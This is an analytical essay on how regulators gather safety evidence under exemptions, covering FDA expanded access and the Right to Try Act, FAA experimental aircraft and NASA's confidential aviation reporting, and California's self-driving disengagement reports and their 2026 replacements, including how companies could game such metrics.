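Manufacturers worry that if an expanded access patient comes to harm, FDA will impose a clinical hold, which stops a company from giving the drug to anyone, including the people in its trials. For its 2017 review, GAO interviewed nine manufacturers, chosen to include large and small companies, so their answers may not be typical of the industry. Some said this worry could lead them to refuse patients. They also found FDA's guidance unclear, and GAO partly agreed. Of the nine guidance documents and standard letters it checked, only one mentioned how FDA uses data from expanded access, and it gave no specific examples.

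FDA's records suggest that the danger is small. From 2005 to 2014, the agency handled more than 10,000 expanded access requests, which involved 1,033 commercial drug programmes. It put two of these programmes on hold, one only partially, because of serious adverse events in patients treated through expanded access, and it later lifted both holds. By comparison, it put 7.9% of all commercial programmes on hold for any reason.

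FDA officials also reviewed the agency's 321 decisions on marketing applications from 2010 to 2016. None of the refusals was based on adverse events from expanded access. Such events alone led FDA to add potentially unfavourable information to a drug's label only once, and that was a warning about an interaction with another drug. FDA approved 84% of the drugs that had been through expanded access and 76% of the others. Manufacturers are more willing to supply a drug late in its development, when they already have evidence that it is safe and works, so this difference doesn't show that expanded access helps a drug win approval.

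FDA staff compiled these figures, and FDA is the agency manufacturers are worried about, but holds and refusals are formal decisions and hard to miscount. A more serious weakness is that the figures cover only manufacturers that agreed to supply a drug, and those with the riskiest drugs may have declined. The figures also omit smaller setbacks, such as delays while a company answers extra questions from FDA's reviewers.

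Even so, the average risk looks low. If a hold cost a company $100 million, two holds in 1,033 programmes would mean an expected loss of about $200,000 per programme. A large company can absorb that. A small company with only one drug has more reason to worry, because a hold could put it out of business.

In October 2017 FDA revised its guidance to reassure manufacturers. FDA said that it knew of no case in which adverse events from expanded access had prevented an approval, and that its reviewers understood how ill these patients were. GAO's *Investigational Drugs* (2019) reports what ten manufacturers thought of the revision. Seven called it an improvement, and one of them said it had contributed to the company's decision to allow access. Two saw no improvement, and one didn't know about the guidance. Four of the ten, including two that saw an improvement, thought the worry about adverse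 events might never go away completely.

Two manufacturers also thought it would be unfair for FDA to count harms from expanded access but not benefits. One pointed to a statement in the guidance that the programme was unlikely to yield useful data on whether a drug works. A company that believes only bad results will count has little reason to collect data.

### The Right to Try Act

Congress went further in 2018 with the Right to Try Act, which lets a patient get an unapproved drug without permission from FDA or an ethics committee. The patient must have a life-threatening disease, have run out of approved treatments and be unable to join a trial, and the manufacturer must agree. The Act also shields the manufacturer from liability (Congressional Research Service, *Right to Try*, 2018).

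FDA may not count a patient's outcome against the drug unless it decides the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety, in which case it must give the manufacturer a written justification. FDA may also use an outcome if the manufacturer asks it to. A manufacturer can therefore ask FDA to consider good outcomes and usually keep bad ones out of the review.

FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) requires manufacturers to report once a year on the number of doses and patients, the uses of the drug, and any known serious adverse events and their outcomes. "Known" means that the company is aware of the event. During the consultation, someone asked FDA to make companies look for harm. FDA declined because it didn't want to make the rule more burdensome than necessary and wasn't convinced that looking would produce relevant information. It also declined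 to require outcomes for patients who had no serious adverse event. FDA estimated that the rule would cost industry about $5,300 a year.

FDA says that manufacturers must still report suspected reactions under the ordinary safety rules for drugs under test, and it can ask questions about a yearly summary. But the first summaries, covering everything since May 2018, were not due until 31 March 2023, so a serious event in June 2018 might not have appeared in one for almost five years.

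What the public gets is a small table, FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*:

| Period | Products whose outcomes FDA used to judge safety | Products whose makers asked FDA to use the outcomes | Products whose outcomes FDA did not use in reviewing an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

These are counts of products, each of which might have gone to one patient or a hundred. The same product may appear in more than one period, so the number of distinct products could be lower than 21. Patients may have been harmed despite the zeros in the first column, because a death would not appear there unless FDA considered it critical to judging the drug's safety. The last column doesn't prove that the Act prevented FDA from using anything, because a manufacturer may not have applied for approval yet, leaving FDA with no application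 to review.

Manufacturers must tell FDA how many patients they treated and which serious adverse events they know of, but the public table leaves both out. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing from the table about whether Right to Try is dangerous.

### Did use protection bring more access or better evidence?

The Act doesn't seem to have brought much access. Manufacturers reported 12 products in its first four and a half years. *30 Percent of Drugs Used in Expanded Access Programs are Later Approved* (Mezher, 2017) reports that FDA officials identified 408 different drugs among the single-patient expanded access requests the agency allowed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. That is 34 times as many, a wide gap even though the periods differ and product counts are a poor guide to the number of patients.

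The Act combined use protection with freedom from FDA review and from liability, so the effect of use protection alone is hard to isolate. The combination attracted few manufacturers, so use protection probably didn't attract many by itself, unless the other parts of the Act put companies off. Freedom from review may have done so, because some companies apparently want FDA review. When GAO looked at the websites of 29 manufacturers in 2019, more than half of the companies stated that they required further steps, such as FDA review, after approving a request.

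Use protection also leaves manufacturers with other reasons to refuse requests. Those that GAO interviewed in 2017 worried about running short of the drug, the cost of handling requests, and losing trial volunteers, since patients in a trial might get a placebo. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* similarly says that the Act removes some of manufacturers' concerns but not others. Even the protection from lawsuits may have addressed a problem that hardly existed. Mezher reports that FDA officials searched three legal databases for product liability suits over expanded access treatment and found none.

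The Act has contributed even less evidence. FDA did not use outcomes from any of the listed products to judge safety, and no manufacturer asked it to. If the unravelling argument held here, companies with good outcomes would have volunteered them. Perhaps the manufacturers had no application under review or had collected no persuasive evidence.

Expanded access has no use protection, yet it produced the dinutuximab data. In January 2018 FDA also approved Lutathera, a treatment for rare tumours of the pancreas and gut, partly on data the manufacturer submitted from some of the roughly 1,200 patients who had received it through expanded access. In both cases hundreds of patients took the same drug and somebody recorded what happened to them, which seems to have mattered more than any promise about how FDA would use the results.

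The testing example from economic theory helps explain why Right to Try did so little. The Act made bad news less damaging for companies to report, which should encourage them to look for it. But it also removed liability, so companies had less to lose if patients were harmed and less reason to look for harm, and it didn't require anyone to do so.

### Approval based on a handful of patients

FDA has since proposed a different incentive. In February 2026 it published draft guidance on treatments designed for very small numbers of patients with rare diseases, for whom a randomised trial is not feasible. An official quoted by RAPS said the draft offers a path to approval "based on the experience of individuals". Companies cannot profit from compassionate use, as HealthDay's *New FDA Proposal Aims to Help Patients With Hard to Treat Diseases* points out, but under the proposal they could sell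 the treatment.

A company in this position would have a good reason to record outcomes carefully, which it never had under Right to Try. It would also have a strong reason to leave out failures. If a treatment works in four of five patients, a company that omits the fifth can report a success rate of 100% instead of 80%. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the draft would require developers to share data faster and more fully than usual. To guard against omissions, FDA would need to know about every patient from the start of treatment, before anyone could tell who would do well.

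## Flight tests and confidential reports in experimental aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has a complete list of experimental aircraft because nobody may legally fly one without a certificate. FDA would need a similar list of rare-disease patients. But FAA rarely requires owners to report what they learned from their flights, so most of the public evidence comes from accident investigations. A separate programme collects confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses from across US aviation.

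### What an experimental certificate permits

The FAA must approve an ordinary aircraft's design before the aircraft can get a standard airworthiness certificate. An experimental certificate lets the owner fly without that approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Certificates* lists the permitted purposes, which include research and development, flight tests to show that a design meets the regulations, crew training, exhibitions, air races and market surveys. Hobbyists can also get an experimental certificate for an aircraft they built themselves.

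An applicant must state what the aircraft will be used for and identify it, for example with photographs. After inspecting the aircraft, the FAA can ask for any other information it needs to protect the public. For an experiment, the applicant must also estimate the number of flights or the time required, and say where the flights will take place. A manufacturer that wants to demonstrate an aircraft to customers needs a maintenance programme and must normally show that the aircraft has flown for 50 hours, or for 5 hours if it is an altered version of an approved type.

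Operating limits keep the early flights away from other people. Under *Aircraft having experimental certificates*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the pilot must stay inside an area assigned by the FAA until someone has shown that the aircraft is controllable at all its normal speeds and has no hazardous features. This is a simple form of the staged expansion that regulators later used for robotaxis. Unless the FAA authorises otherwise, the pilot must fly by day, navigate by sight and avoid densely populated areas. The regulation also forbids airline-style commercial service and requires the pilot to tell everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental.

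Before July 2026, FAA could relax these limits by allowing particular aircraft to take off and land over densely populated areas. Since then, it may let certain experimental aircraft fly over those areas in every phase of flight, according to its *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*.

### How much the regulator learns

These rules require an applicant to estimate the number of flights in advance, but they don't require anyone to report how many took place, report what went wrong, or publish test results. The FAA can add conditions to an individual certificate, so some holders may face further requirements. Operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates transport accidents, if an aircraft crashes, but that duty also applies to aircraft with approved designs.

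A manufacturer still has a good reason to collect careful data. To sell a new airliner, it needs the FAA to approve the design, and it uses flights under an experimental certificate to prove to the FAA that the design complies. The certificate therefore mainly helps its holder produce private evidence for a later application.

Certificates for research, compliance tests and market surveys last up to three years before renewal, but a certificate for an amateur-built aircraft normally has no expiry date. A hobbyist therefore has no later application to prepare for, and the aircraft's owner can fly it for decades without showing anyone the original test results.

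FAA asks for much more from companies that test reusable suborbital rockets, which do not reach orbit. It can give them an experimental permit for research, showing compliance with licensing rules or crew training, much the same purposes as an experimental certificate. The permit lasts one year and can be renewed, but the company may not carry paying passengers or cargo under it. Under Part 437 of the federal rules, the company must record every anomaly in a safety-critical system, find the root causes and correct them before the next flight. It must report some of these anomalies, and the corrections, to FAA. If a hobbyist's engine loses power for ten seconds and recovers, FAA will probably never hear about it, but a rocket company would at least have to record and explain a similar fault.

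Reporting under early drone exemptions went further in one respect, because it covered exposure, meaning how much operators flew. Around 2015, before the United States had a general rule for small commercial drones, companies flew under individual exemptions. The accompanying air traffic authorisation typically required monthly reports of flights, hours, equipment malfunctions and lost radio links, so the FAA could calculate how often drones lost contact per hour of flight. A general rule replaced most of these exemptions in 2016. It requires operators to report serious injuries and property damage above $500, but not their flights or hours, so the FAA lost a source of exposure data when most operators stopped needing exemptions.

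In a 2020 review of FAA's drone test sites, GAO found that FAA wasn't making full use of the flight data it received. GAO recommended that FAA make a plan for analysing the data and tell the public more about what the sites were contributing.

### What investigators found about amateur-built aircraft

The best public evidence on experimental aircraft comes from the NTSB's *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012). Nearly 33,000 such aircraft were on the US register at the time, most of them built from kits. A builder must do more than half of the fabrication and assembly, and then test the aircraft in what the FAA calls Phase I, usually 25 or 40 flight hours over a thinly populated area without passengers. Phase I ends when the builder writes in the logbook that the aircraft has flown the required hours and is safe. The FAA did not have to review the test plan or the results.

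NTSB compared accidents involving amateur-built aircraft from 2001 to 2010 with those of similar factory-built aircraft on similar flights, and investigated in detail every amateur-built aircraft accident in 2011. It also analysed an anonymous online survey by the Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), a club for builders and owners. NTSB sent postcards to 22,000 registered owners to encourage replies, and the survey produced 4,923 usable responses. NTSB staff also talked to FAA officials, builders and kit manufacturers.

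Amateur-built aircraft made up nearly 10% of the general aviation fleet (roughly all civil aircraft except airliners) but flew only 4% of its hours. In 2011 they had about 15% of its accidents and 21% of its fatal accidents. Over the previous decade, their accident rate per aircraft was nearly twice that of the comparison group. Per hour flown, their accident rate was 2.5 to 3 times as high, and their fatal accident rate was about four times as high. The NTSB thought its method probably overstated the comparison group's rates, which would make the true gap wider.

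The hours came from FAA's annual survey of aircraft activity, because certificate holders did not have to report them. The accident counts also had problems. In 2010 FAA's administrator, Randy Babbitt, said that amateur-built aircraft accounted for 27% of accidents, far above NTSB's figure for the following year. NTSB and FAA checked which aircraft in the 2001–2010 accident records were really amateur-built, and the total fell.

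The 224 accidents in 2011 killed 67 people. The study's main text places 34 of the accidents in Phase I, though its summary says 32. Eight of the 34 were fatal, and the most common causes were engine failure and loss of control in flight. The pilot was alone in 32 of the 34, so the ban on passengers probably saved lives even though the tests gave the FAA little information.

Nobody can calculate how dangerous Phase I is from these numbers, because the study has no total of builders' test-flight hours. The FAA could have fixed this by having each builder report their total hours once, at the end of Phase I.

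The risk in second-hand aircraft is also uncertain. Ten accidents happened on the first flight of a new aircraft, and 14 happened on a new owner's first flight in a used one. Used aircraft made up 125 of the 227 aircraft in the 2011 accidents, but only about 27% of the completed aircraft in the EAA survey. If the survey represented the fleet, a used aircraft was more than three times as likely to have an accident as one that still belonged to its builder. But builders may have been more likely than buyers to answer a survey from a builders' club. If used aircraft were really 40% of the fleet, the ratio would fall to about 1.8. FAA's register could not provide the true share, because it did not distinguish used aircraft from those still owned by their builders.

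The NTSB also examined whether poor testing had contributed to the accidents. It reviewed the FAA's files on 223 of the 227 aircraft and found no consistent evidence that test plans existed, or of their quality. In the survey, 37% of builders called their plan very detailed, 47% somewhat detailed and 16% somewhat informal. Some builders never wrote a flight manual, which left later buyers without a record of how the aircraft behaved near its limits.

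### What became of the recommendations

NTSB made 12 recommendations to FAA and four to EAA. It wanted FAA to require a fuel system test before the first flight and a report of the results. NTSB thought such a test could catch faults like the loose fuel line fitting that caused a fire on an amateur-built aircraft over Ohio in April 2011, when the aircraft had about four hours of flight time. Canada already required a fuel flow test and a form reporting the result.

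The NTSB also recommended that builders submit a flight test plan for the FAA to accept and keep on file, and that an inspector check the test records and flight manual before Phase I could end. In the United Kingdom, builders already had to agree on their test programme with a test pilot from the aviation authority.

Homebuilders reacted intensely to the study, and Kitplanes' *Amateur-Built Aircraft Safety Study* describes confusion about where the data came from and why NTSB wanted the changes. FAA did adopt one of the study's ideas in 2014, when it began letting a qualified second pilot take part in some test flights.

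The recommendations on data seem to have had less effect. NTSB had asked FAA to revise the regulation on what applicants must submit and, where necessary, its guidance. In July 2026 that regulation still mentioned neither a fuel system test nor a flight test plan. On its web page for builders, *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft*, FAA asks for a registration certificate, a builder's log, which covers construction but not flight, photographs or drawings, an eligibility statement and a letter describing the programme. FAA may have dealt with testing in other guidance, and an inspector can ask for more, but the basic application still doesn't include the evidence that NTSB found missing.

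### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). The crew told their company, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

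The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill this gap. FAA pays for it, but NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, runs it, because FAA expected people to report more freely to an agency that could not punish them. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an incident or hazard on a form and sends it to NASA. One strip of the form identifies the sender.
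2. NASA checks whether the report describes an accident or a crime. It passes accidents to NTSB and FAA, and crimes to the Justice Department and FAA, with the names still attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA can use the strip to contact the sender with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
4. NASA deletes any other details that could identify the sender or anyone else in the report. If the hazard is urgent, it then promptly alerts FAA and other interested parties.
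5. NASA publishes findings from the reports. It also maintains a public database of reports without names.

People who file reports get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use a report in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. If the FAA discovers a violation in some other way, it waives fines and licence suspensions for a person who reported the incident to NASA within ten days of the violation or of when they should have known about it. The violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have had no violation on record with the FAA in the previous five years.

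Suppose a pilot climbs above the assigned altitude by mistake and a controller tells the FAA. The pilot can show the stamped strip to prove that they filed a report on time. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension. This is more lenient than the theory of self-reporting requires for violations that are already known, since a pilot who reports a mistake the FAA would never have discovered faces no penalty.

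It is hard to tell how much of the reporting depends on this leniency, because people who send reports also get confidentiality. Eisenbraun, in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, asked whether immunity was the vital provision. Researchers could compare reports from people who broke a rule with reports from people who only saw something go wrong, since witnesses don't need immunity.

### What voluntary reports cannot show

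Suppose pilots at one airline make 100 altitude errors in a year and report 10% of them, while pilots at another make 40 and report 50%. NASA receives 10 reports about the first airline and 20 about the second, so the safer airline appears to be twice as bad. Similarly, if a union reminds its members to file reports, the number of reports may double even though flying has become no more dangerous.

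Even if NASA knew how many flights each airline had made, it would not know what share of errors the pilots had reported. That share probably varies by type of error, too. A pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake has more reason to want the stamped strip than one who made a mistake alone. The database may therefore overrepresent visible errors, and it underrepresents the worst outcomes because accidents go to the NTSB.

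The reports can establish a minimum number of errors, since 500 honest reports of separate altitude errors mean that at least 500 happened. But both pilots and a controller may report the same error, and once NASA has returned the identification strips, it is harder to check for duplicates or ask senders what they meant.

These weaknesses matter much less for finding a new hazard. An investigator needs a detailed and candid account to learn what can go wrong, and needs a complete count only to learn how often it happens. One report from the United crew could have warned TWA about the approach to Dulles, even though nobody knew how often pilots misunderstood that instruction.

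### Confidential pooling or publication

In confidential pooling, organisations send reports to a trusted body, which removes the names and shares the lessons. Its main advantage is revealing events that would otherwise stay hidden. If published reports of near misses named the airline, it could lose customers and the pilot could lose a job, so fewer people would report. The FAA says that nobody has breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management, which matters because a single leak could discourage reports for years.

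Critics can reply that secrecy shields operators. Passengers and insurers can't use nameless reports to choose a safer airline, or to tell an airline that has the same near miss every month from one that had it once. The FAA can't use the reports to find the worst operators either, because NASA removes the names before the FAA sees them.

This objection would be decisive if confidential reports were aviation's only safety evidence, but they aren't. The FAA can still investigate a violation it learns about from another source, and the NTSB publishes its accident investigations. A confidential report to NASA can therefore keep an airline's name off a near miss, but not off a crash. Pooling is much riskier in an industry where serious harm is hard to see from outside, because a confidential report may be the only record of that harm.

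Operators named in public reports can also have some protection. The law bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so NTSB can name the operator and explain the cause without supplying evidence for a suit against it. Victims can still sue using other evidence. A regulator could similarly publish permit holders' serious events and exposure by name while pooling accounts of near misses.

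Removing names from reports protects the senders only if there are enough possible senders. Thousands of American pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so a report without a name could have come from many of them. If only three companies hold a permit, and only one operates in Phoenix, a report about a Phoenix street identifies the company. Deleting the city would protect the company, but might remove the detail that the other two need to find the same fault.

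## Counts of disengagements by self-driving cars in California

A California permit to test self-driving cars works much like a conditional exemption, because it lets a company use public roads before its cars qualify for commercial service. From 2014, every company that tested on the state's public roads had to report its disengagements, meaning switches from automated to manual driving because of a failure or a safety concern. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports each year under the companies' names, whereas pilots who report to NASA are kept anonymous. In April 2026 the DMV abolished the disengagement reports and adopted other measures.

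### What companies had to report

Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, switching off the automation in a car with a test driver counted as a disengagement if a failure of the technology was detected or if safe operation required the driver to take immediate control. In a car with no driver, it counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required deactivating the technology.

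Each report covered the 12 months to the end of November. For every disengagement, the company gave the type of road, whether a driver was on board, who or what switched the automation off, and a plain-language description of the cause. It also reported how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

Companies had to report disengagements only from tests on California's public roads. The rule applied to holders of testing permits, and a company needs no permit to run a simulation or use a private track. It did not cover automation below Level 3 on the scale set by SAE International, an engineering standards body, because California does not class it as autonomous. At Level 3 the system does all the driving but a person must be ready to take over when asked, while below Level 3 a person has to supervise constantly. Commercial service was also exempt because it requires a deployment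 permit, and the regulations for those permits did not mention disengagements.

This last exclusion became important because companies cannot charge passengers under a testing permit, so paid rides never appeared in the disengagement reports. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). DMV learned from social media and the news that driverless cars had begun to block streets in San Francisco.

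### What the 2019 ranking hid

For 2019, Waymo reported 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles, Cruise 0.082 and Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, 10.6. A reader could easily conclude that Waymo was slightly better than Cruise and that Aurora was more than 100 times worse than either.

The difference between Waymo's and Cruise's disengagement rates is too small to show which has the lower true rate. Waymo had 110 disengagements in about 1.45 million miles and Cruise had 68 in about 831,000. If their true rates were the same, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. The Chinese company Baidu had a lower rate than either, with six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, but a count of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.02 to 0.12 per 1,000 miles.

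Chance cannot explain Aurora's figure, but the choice of roads might explain part of it. Suppose the same software has 0.02 disengagements per 1,000 miles on freeways and 0.5 on city streets. A company that drives 90% of its test miles on freeways would report a rate of about 0.07, and one that drives 90% in the city would report about 0.45. Companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but broke down their mileage only by car and month, so outsiders could not calculate separate rates for freeways and city streets.

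Instructions to test drivers also affect the count. Suppose a company's cars get into 20 doubtful situations in 100,000 miles. The software would handle 19 of them and crash in the other, but the drivers cannot tell in advance which one that is. If the company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, it will have 20 disengagements and probably no crash. If it tells them to wait until a crash looks imminent, it may have only two disengagements, a 90% lower rate, but the testing will be more dangerous because drivers who wait will sometimes react too late.

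Even the cautious company might not report all 20, because a driver's takeover counted only if safe operation required it. The company could replay each situation in a simulator, decide that the car would have coped in 19 of them, and report one disengagement. Another company could reasonably assume that a worried driver had good cause and report all 20. The same cars and drivers could therefore produce rates that differ by a factor of 20. (The numbers in these examples are invented.)

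Each disengagement also counts equally in a total, however serious it was. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated driving system shutting down. The system had shut down because a diagnostic check misread a tiny rounding discrepancy. That shutdown adds one to the annual total, as does a driver taking over a little early near a school.

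### Was it better than nothing?

Companies had complained about the count for years. FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) reports that developers called it neither a relevant nor an accurate measure of technical progress. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, published an essay that year called *The Disengagement Myth*. These companies had an interest in discrediting a number that could embarrass them, but the DMV also warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

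Defenders of the reports could answer that the public had little else. NHTSA did not begin to collect crash reports on automated vehicles until 2021. California already required crash reports for test cars, but only the disengagement reports included mileage. That mileage covered only tests in California, so nobody could use it to calculate a company's national crash rate.

The descriptions of causes were also useful, where companies supplied them. In 2018 Banerjee and colleagues published an analysis of 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over about 1.1 million miles, and attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning software that perceives the road and decides what to do. But only nine of the 20 companies that had to report for 2017 gave specific data on why their technology had failed, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. An analysis of causes therefore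 mostly reflects the companies that gave the most detail.

The reports could also give a rough idea of one company's progress. Waymo reported one disengagement every 5,596 miles in 2017 and one about every 13,000 miles in 2019. If it drove on similar roads, gave its drivers the same instructions and interpreted the rule the same way in both years, its software improved considerably, but outsiders could not check whether those conditions held.

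So the defence justifies publishing mileage and the causes of disengagements, and perhaps tracking one company over time, but not ranking companies. A ranking that favours easy roads and drivers who are reluctant to take over can be worse than no ranking, because it gives companies a reason to choose both.

### Did the count discourage caution?

A company that wants a low count has a reason to tell its drivers to take over from the software less often. DMV did not penalize high counts, and the rule set no maximum number of disengagements. DMV did suspend one company's testing permit, as CollisionWeek notes, but for failing to file a report. A high count mainly brought bad publicity, which is part of the harm a company suffers from a reported flaw in the economic models of testing.

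There appears to be no public evidence on whether companies discouraged drivers from taking over as a precaution. A falling disengagement rate could mean that the software improved or that drivers became more reluctant to take over. To tell which, a researcher would need the companies' instructions to drivers, or takeover rates for the same cars in a state such as Arizona, which did not require disengagement reports.

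The closest evidence is a 2016 study of the California reports by Dixit, Chand and Nair, which found that exposure to automatic disengagements made test drivers more likely to take control. Takeovers therefore depend on the driver's trust in the car as well as the car's performance, and a company could influence that trust through training. The study does not show that any company did so to lower its count.

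The California DMV took the problem seriously, though it did not claim to have found a case of it. It wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the new data should reflect actual performance rather than "operational decisions or conservative safety practices".

### The rule of three

The advantage of counting disengagements is that they happen often. Waymo's cars had 63 in about 353,000 miles in 2017, which is enough to estimate the underlying rate to within about 25%. Deaths are far rarer. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year in roughly 3.3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have had about a 1 in 240 chance of a death in Waymo's 2017 test miles.

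The rule of thumb that a fleet with no events in *n* miles may still have a true rate as high as 3/*n* is called the rule of three. If a fleet averages *r* events per mile, and the events are independent of each other, the chance that it has none in *n* miles is about *e^(−rn)*. The upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n*

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of recording no events would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound.

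A fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles (3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million, treating each death as a separate crash). Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation arrived at 275 million in 2016 because they used a slightly lower human death rate. At their 2025 pace, all the companies testing in California would together need about 28 years to drive 250 million miles. If they had no deaths in one year's 9 million miles, the upper bound on their death rate would still be about 33 per 100 million miles, or 28 times the human rate.

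The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 250 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet ten times safer would have about a 74% chance of none. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 395 million miles. The calculation also holds only if the death rate stays constant, but companies update their software many times over such distances. An update could make the car safer or introduce a new fault, and nobody can tell which from the miles driven before it.

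Regulators therefore need to count something that happens more often than deaths, is closely related to harm, and is hard for the company to manipulate. Disengagements met only the first requirement.

### The measures adopted in April 2026

The California DMV originally planned to collect more data on disengagements. The deleted passages in its *Express Terms* (2026) would have required monthly reports of any occasion when a test driver thought it appropriate to switch the automation off, with the software version and a detailed classification of the cause. The industry was united against the plan.

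The rules DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 dropped disengagement reports. DMV said it "no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful metric" of safety performance. It accepted the companies' argument that drivers often switch the automation off for discretionary or routine reasons that do not indicate a failure. NHTSA, however, still requires Zoox to report disengagements under its federal exemption.

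DMV's explanation overstates how much the old rule covered. The department wrote that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The old rule covered only detected failures and takeovers required for safety, so DMV's description is closer to the plan it had just abandoned. DMV could have kept the requirement to report takeovers required for safety and defined them more tightly.

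This table gives the four main replacements. The definitions come from the California State Assembly paper, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for testing and a separate *Order to Adopt* for commercial service.

| Measure | What the company must report | Testing | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction in the driving system, or elsewhere in the vehicle, prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis | Monthly, for cars with a test driver | Quarterly, for Level 3 cars |
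| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane on a public road and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 cars |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Monthly | Not required |
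| Miles travelled | The miles each car drives in autonomous mode on public roads | Monthly, separately for tests with and without a driver | Quarterly |

(Level 4 and 5 cars do not need a person ready to take over, although Level 4 cars can drive themselves only in certain conditions.)

System failures include cases where the driving system still works but performs worse than it should. Companies must now report system failures even if a simulation predicts that the car would not have crashed. For each immobilisation, the company must say how long the car was stopped, what staff did to move it, and whether it was on rail tracks or in the way of an emergency vehicle. Companies must also send the DMV copies of the crash reports they file with NHTSA, for commercial service as well as testing.

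The most valuable change is probably that commercial fleets now have to report to DMV how far each car drives, which NHTSA's general order does not require. With the mileage and the crash reports, DMV should be able to calculate crash rates for all of a company's autonomous driving in California.

The public may see less of the data than DMV does. The new reporting rules do not require DMV to publish the data. The old rule did not either, but DMV published the reports anyway. Under the January 2026 draft, companies also submit a version with confidential business information removed, and DMV may have to release that version if someone requests it under the state's public records law.

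It is too early to judge the new data. Monthly reporting for test cars began 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect the day the DMV adopted them, each company would have had to file only about three monthly reports by early December 2026.

### What a company could still game

**System failures** leave the most room for interpretation. Suppose a car's sensors and computers are working but its software misses a cyclist, and the test driver brakes in time. Under the old rule, the company had to report this because safe operation required the driver to take over. Under the new rule, it could argue that one misjudgement is not a malfunction that prevents reliable driving "on a sustained basis". DMV could reply that the definition includes degraded performance and that its reporting form lists software problems as a cause. But DMV would first have to learn of the takeover,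 and companies no longer have to report takeovers that they attribute to something else. The new measure may therefore omit some of the most informative events, in which only the driver prevented a crash.

**Immobilisations** are harder to hide, because a stationary car in a traffic lane annoys other people, who report it. But if a stuck car drives off by itself after a remote assistant gives it advice, the stop does not count, however long it lasted, because nobody retrieved or drove the car. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The Assembly paper says that they eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. The number of reportable immobilisations that day could have been anything from zero to 1,593, depending on how many times a person had to drive a stopped car. Requiring companies to report every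 stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane would remove the ambiguity.

Counting **hard braking** requires almost no judgement, since a computer can apply the thresholds to the car's own records. But a company can program its cars to stay just below them. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) needs about 33 metres to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared, and about 41 metres at 4.9, which is not reportable. Gentler braking is better if the car has detected the danger early, but much worse if a child has just run into the road. Counting cautious takeovers creates the same problem, because a company can improve its figures by discouraging something that is sometimes necessary. DMV reduced the problem by asking what object the car was braking for. Repeated hard braking for no recognised object would suggest a fault, while hard braking for a pedestrian might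 be right.

The 35 mph limit also makes companies' rates of hard braking difficult to compare. DMV restricted the measure to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there, but companies do not have to report how many miles they drove on them. A company that tests mainly on 25 mph streets will have a low rate of hard braking per mile no matter how its cars behave.

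**Miles travelled** are the easiest of the four to check, because an inspector can compare them with odometers and the cars' logs. But a company can lower every per-mile rate, including its crash rate, by adding easy freeway miles. The DMV collects the coordinates of each failure, immobilisation and braking event but only each car's total mileage, so it has kept the main weakness of the old reports. It could correct this by requiring companies to report mileage by road type and speed limit, which their computers already record.

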